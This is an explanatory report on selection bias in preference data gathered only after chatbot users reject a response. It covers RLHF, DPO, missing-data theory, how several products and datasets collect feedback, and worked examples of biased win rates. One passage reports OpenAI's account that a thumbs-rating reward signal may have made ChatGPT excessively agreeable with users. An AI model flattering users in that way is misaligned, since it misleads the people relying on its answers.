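# Selection bias in preference data collected only after users reject a response

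## What does it mean to ask for a preference only after a rejection?

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person liked better. Developers use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people want. Much of this data comes from paid labelers, who compare responses on request. Some AI products collect it from their own users instead, and some of those ask for a comparison only after a user rejects the first response, for example by pressing a "regenerate" button. Users who were satisfied with the first response are never asked. This can create selection bias, which occurs when the quantity being studied differs between the people in a data set and the people it should describe. Here, that quantity is what users like, and the data set includes only users who were dissatisfied with the first response.

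### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for using comparisons to change a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes methods that reward correct answers in domains such as mathematics, but it is still the main method for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

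In the usual set-up, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the language model produces two responses to a prompt x, and a labeler then picks one. Both responses exist before anybody judges either. To get from such picks to a score, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two responses and r(x, y) for the reward. Then

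P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimizes −log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser), averaged over the recorded comparisons. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Since the average includes only recorded comparisons, the reward model can only be as representative as they are.

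Predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons can show whether one response is better than another, but not whether either is good. Lambert similarly notes in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer is often better than the alternative without being correct.

An economist would recognize the formula. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states outright that it is a binary logit, and traces its descent from Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s. The derivation starts from utility, meaning how much a given user values a given response. Utility is the reward plus a term that the analyst cannot observe, here called taste and written ε:

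U₁ = r(x, y₁) + ε₁ and U₂ = r(x, y₂) + ε₂.

The user prefers whichever response has the higher U. If the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel (Extreme Value Type I) distribution, their difference follows a logistic distribution, as Heckman (2023) notes in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, and this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed draws instead give the Thurstone-Mosteller model, known in econometrics as probit, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). Fitting a reward model therefore means estimating a choice model, so econometric methods for choice data with missing observations apply with little change.

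The literature interprets ε in more than one way. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), it is a random disturbance in how one decision maker perceives a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, each agent in a population has its own noise term. The two interpretations give the same formula for a labeler who sees a pair once, but they differ after a rejection. If ε₁ is a passing disturbance, a user who has just pressed "regenerate" draws a new one when comparing, so the rejection doesn't affect the noise in the comparison. If ε₁ is a persistent taste, such as the user's own dislike of bullet points, the same ε₁ that caused the rejection is still present in the comparison.

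Rewards matter because of what they do to the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule π(y | x) that assigns a probability to each response. In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood when this step began, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The exact solution π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), so the odds between two responses depend exponentially on the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.5, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and an error of 0.5 in that lead makes the odds wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

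Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes the reward model out of the chain. They solve the formula for π* backwards to get the reward,

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a normalizing constant that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels, and what is left is a preference probability in terms of the policy itself. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, training then minimizes

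−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with larger steps for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. This method is much simpler to run than RLHF, but it trains the policy directly on any distorted comparisons, with no separate reward model for a developer to test first.

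Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods pursue the same goal only under a condition. If the reference policy favors the losing response by more than the reward difference divided by β, measured in log odds, the optimal RLHF policy still favors it. In such cases, they argue, DPO can lower its loss while the policy still ranks the losing response higher. Z(x) cancels regardless, so their result is best read as a limit on what a falling loss guarantees.

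### One conversation in the log

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a mortgage works. That is the prompt x. The first response, y₁, is a bulleted list. The user has some minimum standard for letting an answer stand, the acceptance threshold c, and rejects the response if its utility falls below it. The indicator S records this:

S = 1 if U₁ < c, and S = 0 otherwise.

If S = 1, the user presses "regenerate" and the model writes a second response, y₂, in plain paragraphs. The product then asks which response is better, and the log holds x, y₁, y₂ and the preference. If S = 0, the user reads the list and moves on, and the log holds only x and y₁.

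The threshold c reflects both a user's standards and their willingness to make the effort of pressing a button. A user who dislikes a response but just closes the window does not count as rejecting it, so a low c can mean that the user is easily pleased or that they don't bother to reject responses. Rejections also provide some information that comparisons lack, because they depend on a response's utility relative to c, whereas comparisons depend only on differences in utility between responses.

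In this report, a rejection is the act that triggers the comparison. Papers on reward models often use "rejected" differently, to mean the response that loses any comparison. A first response that is rejected in this report's sense can still win, as when a user regenerates the mortgage answer, finds the new one worse, and picks the original.

When a user accepts a response, as in the mortgage conversation, the model never generates a second one, so the data lacks both the second response and the user's preference between the two. A skipped question on an ordinary questionnaire leaves only the answer missing. A developer can generate the second response later by running the same model on the stored prompt, as long as the model version and settings are still available. This works because y₂ depends only on information in the log, unless the user typed a complaint for the model to act on. The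 developer can't recover the user's preference this way because it depends on taste, which is not in the log, and the user has left by then.

Training sets often omit the accepted turns. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF data sets available for analysis typically contain prompts, candidate responses and a label for the preferred response, but often lack detailed records of how tasks reached raters. In that format, a comparison made after a rejection looks the same as one from a paid labeler who had no prior complaint. Someone who has only the file cannot work out the rejection rate or what sort of users are missing from it.

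### The target preference rate

What a developer would like to know is how often users would prefer y₂ to y₁ if all of them were to answer, whether or not they would have rejected anything. This is the target preference rate. The log supplies something else:

target rate = P(U₂ > U₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

recorded rate = P(U₂ > U₁, given U₁ < c)

The target rate equals the rejection rate times the recorded rate, plus the acceptance rate times the rate among users who accepted. Suppose 10% of users reject the mortgage list, 80% of those prefer the paragraphs, and 30% of the users who accept the list would also have preferred the paragraphs. The target rate is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35%. A reward model that fits the recorded 80% scores the paragraphs well above the list, even though most users would choose the list. The 30% cannot be calculated from the log, and how far apart the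 real rates are depends largely on how much of the taste behind a rejection persists.

To average over many prompts, the definition needs two more decisions. One is where the second responses come from, since accepted turns have none. The natural choice is the model that would have answered had the user pressed the button. The other is how much each person counts. If every turn has equal weight, a person who sends fifty prompts a day counts fifty times as much as a person who sends one. Rawat warns that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on the sampling scheme. Rejection-only collection adds an unintended weighting toward people who complain often.

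### Three ways for a comparison to be missing

Whether the recorded comparisons can represent the missing ones depends on why those are missing. The usual classification of these reasons goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before Rubin's 1976 paper commonly assumed that gaps in their data arose totally at random.

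That assumption is now called missing completely at random (MCAR), which means that the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the data at all. A chat product would meet it by asking for a comparison on a random 2% of turns, whether or not the user rejected the response, provided that everyone answered. A logging fault that deleted a random half of those comparisons would only shrink the sample.

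Data are missing at random (MAR) when, given what the log contains, the chance of a gap "is the same for all possible values of the missing data", in Rubin's wording as quoted in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013). Suppose people who ask for code press "regenerate" far more often than people who ask for recipes, and the log stores the topic. Suppose also that among people with the same kind of request, pressing the button is unrelated to which response they would prefer. The pooled comparisons then overrepresent people who ask for code, but the comparisons within each topic are a fair sample, so an analyst can restore the right mix of topics by weighting.

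Everything else is missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose two users send the same mortgage question and get the same bulleted list, so their log entries are identical up to that point. One hates lists, which leads her both to regenerate the response and to prefer the new version in paragraphs. The other likes lists and moves on without making a comparison. In the notation above, a low ε₁ makes both U₁ < c and U₂ > U₁ more likely, so whenever ε₁ persists and the log does not capture it, rejection and preference stay linked among users who look alike.

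Seaman and colleagues found that authors had used "missing at random" (MAR) for two different conditions, often citing Rubin for the one he had not defined. Rubin's condition covers only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred. The stronger condition, "everywhere MAR", covers every pattern that could have occurred, and an analyst needs it to show that an estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate. From here on, MAR means everywhere MAR.

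*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that MAR also depends on which variables the analysis includes. If the product had stored each user's attitude to lists, and nothing else linked rejection to preference, the mortgage example would move from MNAR to MAR. The paper also shows that logging and including every variable can make matters worse, because even a fully recorded variable can create a violation of MAR. In its analysis of how sexual identity changed over time in a Stockholm health survey, income was such a variable, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

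A developer cannot tell from the log whether Rubin's condition holds. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* repeats the standard finding that the condition is untestable, and the mortgage example shows why. To distinguish people who hate lists from people with no strong views, the developer would need comparisons that contented users never made, and collecting more rejected turns would not supply them.

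## Which AI products and datasets collect feedback this way?

The clearest known case is ChatGPT, which in 2023 asked users to compare a regenerated response with the one it replaced. In several other products and research datasets, feedback collection also begins when a user is dissatisfied with a response, but they differ in who writes the second response and whether anyone compares the two. Companies have said much less about how they use this feedback than about how they collect it.

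### ChatGPT's question after a regeneration

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recorded the feedback features of ChatGPT's interface as of May 2023. Users could give a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down and add a written comment. They could also regenerate a response, after which ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. This follow-up question matches the mortgage example, except for the option "the same". The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so a developer would have to drop those answers or use a model that does.

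In the same month, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, 62.9% of whom said they had given feedback after regenerating a response. 76.0% had given thumbs ratings, and 29.0% had written comments. The 62.9% doesn't estimate the rate among ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for ChatGPT users and developers, and Prolific, a site for paid research participants, where a screening survey asked about feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent even the users who give feedback.

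The survey is more useful for what it shows about people who reject a response and are then asked to compare. Of the 331 respondents who had ever answered the question, 8% said they did so every time they regenerated a response, 20% most times, 20% about half the time, and 53% less often. A comparison is therefore recorded only if the user rejects the first response and then answers the question. If users reject 10% of first responses and answer half of the questions that follow, only 5% of turns yield a comparison. The choice to answer can add another bias, for example if people answer mainly when the new response is much better. This effect is easier to study than the effect of rejection, because the log still holds both responses when a user ignores the question.

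In this sample, respondents who used the thumbs buttons were also more likely to give feedback after regenerating. This was the strongest association with giving feedback after regenerating, with a Cramér's V of 0.32 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Associations with age, gender and region were weak, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Logs record how often an account has rated responses before, so they could be used to identify users who habitually give feedback.

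The survey also asked people who had given no feedback why they hadn't. Of the 78 who replied, 27 did not know about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. The sample is small, but it suggests that users' reasons for not giving feedback often have little to do with what they think of the response.

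Some of the recorded answers may not have been comparisons. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of often having to regenerate GPT-4 responses because of server problems. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse, even though the first attempt had produced only an error message. The user wanted an "other" option to explain this. A software developer described the same fault in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, and pointed out that after a network failure people might take "better" to mean faster. Neither post shows how common this was or whether OpenAI filtered such answers out. If it did not, the data would contain labels from people who had not rejected a response.

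By May 2024 ChatGPT also sometimes showed two responses side by side without waiting for a regeneration. A user in the forum thread *Stupid Feature* quoted the request, "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better," and objected to having to choose between two nearly identical answers or two bad ones. These requests can reach people who would have been content with the first response, which is a large advantage for measuring preferences. If OpenAI picked the turns at random and everyone answered, the unobserved comparisons would be missing completely at random. OpenAI has not disclosed how it picks them, and the complaints suggest that some users resent being asked.

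### Products with other triggers

Four years before ChatGPT's regeneration question, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "self-feeding chatbot" that asked for help when a conversation seemed to be going badly. A classifier predicted the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 from the recent messages, including the user's latest reply. If the score fell below 0.5, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" If the score was higher, the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate.

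The user therefore supplied the second response, and nobody compared it with the first. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the chatbot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, instructions such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is", or lists of options. Hancock and colleagues collected 62,000 such answers, all from crowdworkers they had told to chat naturally. Paid workers will usually answer when asked, so the experiment provides little evidence of how many ordinary users would.

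Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and companions, treats regeneration as feedback without asking users any question. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labels a response as bad if the user pressed the retry button to regenerate it, and as acceptable otherwise. The data set holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a response from the chatbot. A reward model trained on such labels scores several candidate responses, and the app shows the user the highest-scoring one. In live tests, the company got its best results by combining retries with a label for whether the conversation ended.

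These labels keep accepted turns in the data, so the feedback does not come only from dissatisfied users. However, Chai has to treat not pressing the button as approval, so its labels do not separate users who like a response from users who seldom press it.

A third trigger is a report of a factual error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, along with additional labeled comparisons, to train GPT-4's reward models. The report does not specify who wrote the alternative responses or how the comparisons related to the flagged ones. Personal taste probably matters less here than in the mortgage example, because whether a statement is true does not depend on the user. But users can only flag errors they notice, so the data may be missing convincing mistakes.

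OpenAI also ran a version of this procedure without users. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed any hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them. If GPT-4 then found no hallucinations in the rewrite, OpenAI used the original and the rewrite as a comparison for the reward model. Original answers in which GPT-4 found no hallucinations produced no comparison, just as ChatGPT's regeneration question collected no data on first responses that users did not regenerate.

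### Data sets built from complaints

Many dissatisfied users type a complaint instead of pressing a button. Two research projects turn these complaints into preference pairs, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a data set of the same name, built from 148,715 multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision or complaints about style. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. It then summarized what each user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new response with that summary as an instruction. In each of the 20,281 resulting pairs, the new response is the preferred one and the response that drew the complaint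 is the rejected one. In other versions of the data set, the model to be trained wrote both responses and was given the summary only when writing the preferred one.

The users never saw the responses labeled as winners. Shi and colleagues tested 500 samples by giving GPT-4o the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist and asking which response was better. GPT-4o chose the labeled winner in just over 70% of cases when GPT-4o had written it, but in only about half when a smaller model had. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this test but kept all of GPT-4o's, so more than a quarter of the pairs in the main version may have the wrong winner or no clear one. The test is rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human judges 57% of the time, though two humans agreed with each other only 63% of the time.

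*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of the same data with 10,467 dissatisfied conversations. It also uses the response that drew the complaint as the loser. The winner is a new response from the model being trained, which is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. Each round of training generates new winners but keeps the same losers. Both projects report gains on benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the users who complained would have preferred the new responses.

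Wang and colleagues first trained their models on a much smaller set of 491 cases, in which a user expressed dissatisfaction, got a revised response and was then satisfied. These cases come closest to ChatGPT's regeneration question, because one person reacted to both responses. But ChatGPT's question allowed the answer "worse", while this set leaves out users who also disliked the revision, so the second response is always the preferred one. In the rest of DRIFT and the main version of WildFeedback, the second response is always preferred because it is assumed to be better.

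Data sets like WildFeedback depend on recognizing dissatisfaction in text. Shi and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 on this task between GPT-4o and human annotators reading other people's conversations, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, checking detectors against the ChatGPT responses that users themselves had marked as dissatisfying. Its data covered 107 conversations and 824 user messages, 17.8% of which followed such a response. Each detector was scored by its precision (the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying response), averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it read only the user's message. These data sets therefore probably miss many dissatisfied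 users who don't say so, and include some people who were only changing the subject.

### How the cases differ

The table sorts the cases by what triggers collection, where the second response comes from, and who decides between the two.

| Case | Trigger | Second response | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's regeneration question | User presses "regenerate" | ChatGPT | The same user |
| ChatGPT's side-by-side request | OpenAI's choice of turn | ChatGPT | The user |
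| Self-feeding chatbot | Classifier predicts low satisfaction | The user | Nobody; the user's version counts as better |
| Chai's retry labels | User presses retry | Chai's chatbot | Nobody; the retry marks the first response as bad |
| Flagged errors, GPT-4 | User reports a false statement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed in detail |
| GPT-4's self-correction | GPT-4 finds a hallucination | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
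| WildFeedback | GPT-4o detects a complaint | GPT-4o or the model to be trained | Nobody for GPT-4o's pairs; GPT-4o filters the others |
| DRIFT, main data | Detected complaint | The model being trained | Nobody; the new response counts as better |
| DRIFT, 491 starting pairs | Detected complaint, then detected satisfaction | ChatGPT | The same user, as read by a model |

ChatGPT's regeneration question is the only case where the user who rejected the first response also judges which of the two is better, so a user's persistent taste can bias the comparisons most directly there. When a model or a labeler judges instead, the user's taste still affects which turns enter the data, but it influences the judgment only through what the user wrote.

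When software decides whether to ask for feedback, as in the self-feeding chatbot, it uses text that the developer can store. Given that text, the decision cannot depend on opinions the user kept private, so the data could be missing at random. When a user decides by pressing a button, part of the reason is not recorded. The advantage of a software trigger is limited, though, because a reward model normally receives only the prompt and the response, not the complaint that followed. The people selected therefore still differ from others with the same prompt and response. And if the chatbot never asks when predicted satisfaction is above 0.5, the log has no answers from those turns that an analyst could weight more heavily.

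### How often users give feedback

Users rarely give ratings that bring them no immediate benefit. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google between March and May 2025. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. A language model that read their messages found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. The researchers suggest that users often have to ask for a correction to get a better answer, but gain nothing from giving praise. Wang and colleagues cite another source's figure that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback.

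Regeneration can be far more common. Chai Research reports that users retried about 20% of its app's responses (14 million of 70 million a day), edited 3% and rated 1%. Irvine and colleagues note that the app requested a rating on only 5% of responses, which explains part of the gap between retries and ratings. Retrying also gets the user a new response, which rating does not. The app is for role-play and companionship, so the 20% rate may not carry over to a general assistant. Even on Chai's app, a dataset built only from retried responses would leave out about four fifths of the turns.

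The people who give feedback may also differ from other users in ways that change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They warn that this is "a different distribution than general Claude.ai traffic" and may contain too many problematic conversations. Signs of user vulnerability became more frequent in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025. They note that this may be because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people give feedback about those mistakes and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the sample. If the same happens with rejections, a correction for selection bias developed for one version of a model might fail for the next, even if users' tastes had not changed.

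### What companies have disclosed about training

OpenAI has confirmed that some user feedback shapes its models. It used flagged errors for GPT-4, and its *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a reward signal based on thumbs ratings in the April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company thinks this signal, along with other changes, may have contributed to the model's excessive agreement with users. It lists side-by-side preferences as a measure for testing new models on a small number of users, rather than as training data.

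OpenAI has not disclosed whether it ever trained a model on answers to the regeneration question. The developer who complained about network errors only assumed that it did. OpenAI promises in the side-by-side request that a choice "will help make ChatGPT better", but that could mean using the comparisons for testing rather than training.

Anthropic has been no more specific about its thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues discuss the risks of training on thumbs ratings only hypothetically, for the case that "such feedback is used". Cooper and Zafiroglu note that Claude and Google's Gemini have feedback features similar to ChatGPT's, but they don't establish that either asks for a comparison after a regeneration. Of the companies here, only Chai has both described its use of regenerations in training and released the data, but its labels are not comparisons.

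## When does a rejection distort the comparison that follows it?

A rejection distorts the comparison that follows if the user's reason for rejecting the first response still affects them when they compare the two. If the reason has passed by then, users prefer one response to the other at the usual rate, and the rejection only changes which pairs enter the data. If the reason is a persistent taste, the recorded preference rate for a given pair is wrong, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not fix it. Rejecting a response can also change how a user judges, for example by putting them in a bad mood, which looks similar in the log but has a different cause.

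### When only the mix of pairs changes

If users reject a response partly because of its content and partly because of a passing mood, and then judge the two responses afresh, the recorded preference rate for any given pair equals the target rate and still follows the Bradley-Terry model.

For example, suppose users prefer response A to response B 76% of the time for the same prompt. The model writes A and B equally often, and users reject A 16% of the time and B 50% of the time. B therefore comes first in about three quarters of the recorded comparisons between A and B. But users prefer A in 76% of these comparisons whichever response comes first, so a reward model that fits them learns the correct difference between A and B.

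The second response still wins 63% of these comparisons, because users reject the worse response more often and so the better one is more often shown second. A developer therefore can't conclude that the labels are biased just because regenerated responses usually win. Checking whether A's win rate against B is the same in both orders is more informative.

This follows from a general result about regression with missing records. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, explain that if the chance of a complete record depends only on the explanatory variables, the estimates are correct in large samples. A regression estimates how the outcome behaves at each value of those variables, so the number of records at each value affects only the precision. Here the explanatory variables are the prompt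 and the two responses, and the outcome is the preference.

The result assumes that the model has the right form. Bartlett and colleagues note that a model that leaves out an interaction estimates an average over the complete records. Suppose a reward model gives bulleted lists the same bonus for every prompt, although users like lists in answers about code and dislike them in recipes. If people who ask about code regenerate more often, the bonus will mostly reflect what they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give a similar example in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, in which the ideal length differs between summaries and creative writing. Bartlett and colleagues expect little bias when a model's form is only slightly wrong.

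A large reward model can represent many such interactions, but it must learn them from comparisons. Pairs in which most users would accept either response are scarce in post-rejection data, because a pair is collected only after a user rejects one of the responses. The reward model therefore has few examples comparing two good responses, even when every label is sound.

### When the taste behind the rejection persists

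Now suppose a user's taste for the first response, ε₁, stays the same from the rejection to the comparison. In the simplest example, the two responses are equally good, and each user's taste for one is independent of their taste for the other. If all users compared them, each response would win half the time.

Rank the users by how much they like the first response, from 0 for the user who likes it least to 1 for the user who likes it most. If they all have the same acceptance threshold and reject at rate p, the users who reject are the bottom fraction p, and their ranks spread evenly from 0 to p. The second response has the same distribution of utilities as the first, so a user at rank q prefers it with probability 1 − q. The average rank among users who reject is p/2, which gives

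recorded rate for the second response = 1 − p/2.

Even if the second response is no better than the first, it wins 90% of the recorded comparisons at a rejection rate of 20%, roughly the rate at which Chai's users retry responses. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that win rate gives the second response a reward lead of 2.2. The comparisons become more one-sided as rejections become rarer. The second response wins 75% of them at a rejection rate of 50%, but 95% at a rate of 10%. These win rates hold for any continuous distribution of tastes. If a model improves and users reject fewer of its responses, the comparisons that are still collected therefore become more misleading.

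The 90% figure assumes that the user's taste stays the same between the rejection and the comparison. Suppose instead that part of the taste is a passing mood, and that an unrelated mood replaces that one before the comparison. With normally distributed tastes and a 20% rejection rate, the second response wins 80% of comparisons if three quarters of the variance in taste persists, 70% if half does, and 50% if none does.

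The bias also shrinks when the two responses share the features that users disagree about. A user who regenerates a bulleted list and gets another one has no reason to prefer the new list for its format. If a user's tastes for the two responses have a correlation of 0.5, the second response wins 78% of comparisons instead of 90%.

Users also differ in how readily they reject responses in general. Suppose half of users never reject anything and the other half reject 40% of first responses. The overall rejection rate is still 20%, but all the comparisons come from users who reject 40% of first responses, so the second response wins 80% of them. If instead a fifth of users reject everything and the rest reject nothing, the second response wins 50% of comparisons, and there is no bias.

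Human raters often differ by a systematic offset, which *PEBS* (Raj) describes, meaning that some people score everything lower than others do. A harsh user rejects more responses, but the harshness lowers both responses' scores equally and cancels when the user compares them. The bias comes from users' tastes for particular responses, not from a general tendency to complain.

Research on preferences suggests that part of a user's taste does not persist, though how much is an empirical question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to sixty years of behavioral research in which people gave answers without holding genuine opinions, or constructed preferences on the spot from the context. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* also lists preference drift during and after labeling as one of the problems of RLHF. However, a user who compares two responses soon after rejecting one is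 still in much the same context, so a preference constructed on the spot could easily last until the comparison.

Other tastes last. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. The fitted model implies that a good knowledge of Italian raises the share of students who prefer Milan to an otherwise evenly matched university from 44% to 80%. A survey of only those students who had already turned Milan down would have reached few Italian speakers and underestimated Milan's appeal.

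In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Their expertise is a hidden trait that affects both which texts they compare and which they choose. A developer could remove the first effect by assigning prompts at random, but that would not be enough for post-rejection comparisons, because a user's taste would still affect whether they rejected the response to the assigned prompt.

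### When one response is better than the other

In the earlier example of A and B, users judged each pair afresh. Now suppose their tastes persist from the rejection to the comparison. Across users, the utilities of A and B are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their means are 1 for A and 0 for B. Users reject any response with utility below 0. As before, they reject A 16% of the time and B 50% of the time, and 76% of all users prefer A. The table shows the recorded preferences if each response comes first equally often. The last column gives the log-odds that A wins, which is also how much more reward a Bradley-Terry model would assign to A than to B.

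| Who compares A and B | A wins | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 76% | 1.15 |
| Users who have just rejected A | 32% | −0.76 |
| Users who have just rejected B | 94% | 2.80 |
| Both groups that rejected a response, pooled | 79% | 1.34 |

Most users prefer A, but B wins 68% of the time after users reject A, because only people with an unusual dislike of A reject it. They value A at −0.53 on average, compared with 1 among all users, while their average value for B is still 0. Users who reject B value it at −0.80 on average, which increases A's lead. The size of each drop is called the inverse Mills ratio, which selection models use as a correction. The drop would be larger if users disagreed more about the rejected response.

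If the same policy writes both responses, it produces A followed by B as often as B followed by A. Selection biases the comparison toward the second response, so it helps B when A comes first and A when B comes first. These errors cancel exactly if the two responses are equally good. Here users reject B about three times as often as A, so about three quarters of the comparisons exaggerate A's lead and the errors cancel only partly. A wins 79% of the pooled comparisons, only 3 percentage points above the true rate.

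This cancellation requires each response to appear in both positions. Suppose a product uses one model, which always writes A, for first responses and another, which always writes B, for regenerations. All the comparisons then come from users who rejected A, and B wins 68% of them. The developer would conclude that the second model is better, although about three quarters of users prefer the first. If the models swapped roles, A would win 94% of the comparisons. The same problem can arise when a single model writes both responses, if the developer changes its settings or tells it to try another approach after a rejection.

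### What a term for position can correct

Statisticians have long had to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. In sports, a team playing at home wins more often than its strength alone would predict. Cattelan describes how analysts add a term for this home advantage to the Bradley-Terry model. In post-rejection comparisons, a similar term h can represent the advantage of the second response:

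log-odds that the second response wins = r(second) − r(first) + h.

In the example with A and B, let g be A's reward lead and h the position term. When A comes first, the log-odds that B wins are 0.76, so −g + h = 0.76. When B comes first, the log-odds that A wins are 2.80, so g + h = 2.80. Solving the two equations gives h = 1.78 and g = 1.02. The true value of g is 1.15, so adding the position term changes the estimate from 1.34, which is 16% too high, to 1.02, which is 12% too low.

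Case-control studies help explain why the term helps but does not fully correct the bias. In these studies, epidemiologists recruit people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls) at different rates, usually because the disease is rare. This is also called choice-based sampling, according to *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022). Suppose a study includes each person with the disease with probability p₁ and each person without it with probability p₀, regardless of their other characteristics. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease in the sample are the odds in the population multiplied by p₁/p₀. If the disease follows a logit model, its log-odds therefore rise by log(p₁/p₀) for everyone. Only the intercept changes, so the model still estimates the effects of smoking or age correctly. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves this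 and adds that only the logistic link function has this property.

In post-rejection comparisons, preferring the second response corresponds to having the disease. If the chance of recording a comparison depended only on that preference, h would absorb log(p₁/p₀) and the estimated rewards would be correct.

But users reject the first response before they see the second, so rejection cannot depend directly on which they would prefer. It depends on U₁, which only partly determines the preference. When A comes first, users who would prefer B reject it 45% of the time, and users who would prefer A reject it 7% of the time. When B comes first, users who would prefer A reject it 62% of the time, and users who would prefer B reject it 12% of the time. The ratios between these rates are 6.8 and 5.2, which shift the log-odds by 1.91 and 1.64. A single position term can only match the average shift,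 1.78, so the remaining difference biases the estimate of A's lead.

In *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* (2023), Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues found the same weakness in health research, where a yes-or-no diagnosis often summarizes a continuous score. Logistic regression gave biased results when the chance of a missing record depended on that score. The bias was usually small unless that dependence was strong. It was larger in simulations where the score's effect on missingness varied with the exposure under study, ranging from 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing to 34% with four fifths missing. Post-rejection data resemble the conditions that produced more bias, because rejection depends strongly on utility and most turns yield no comparison.

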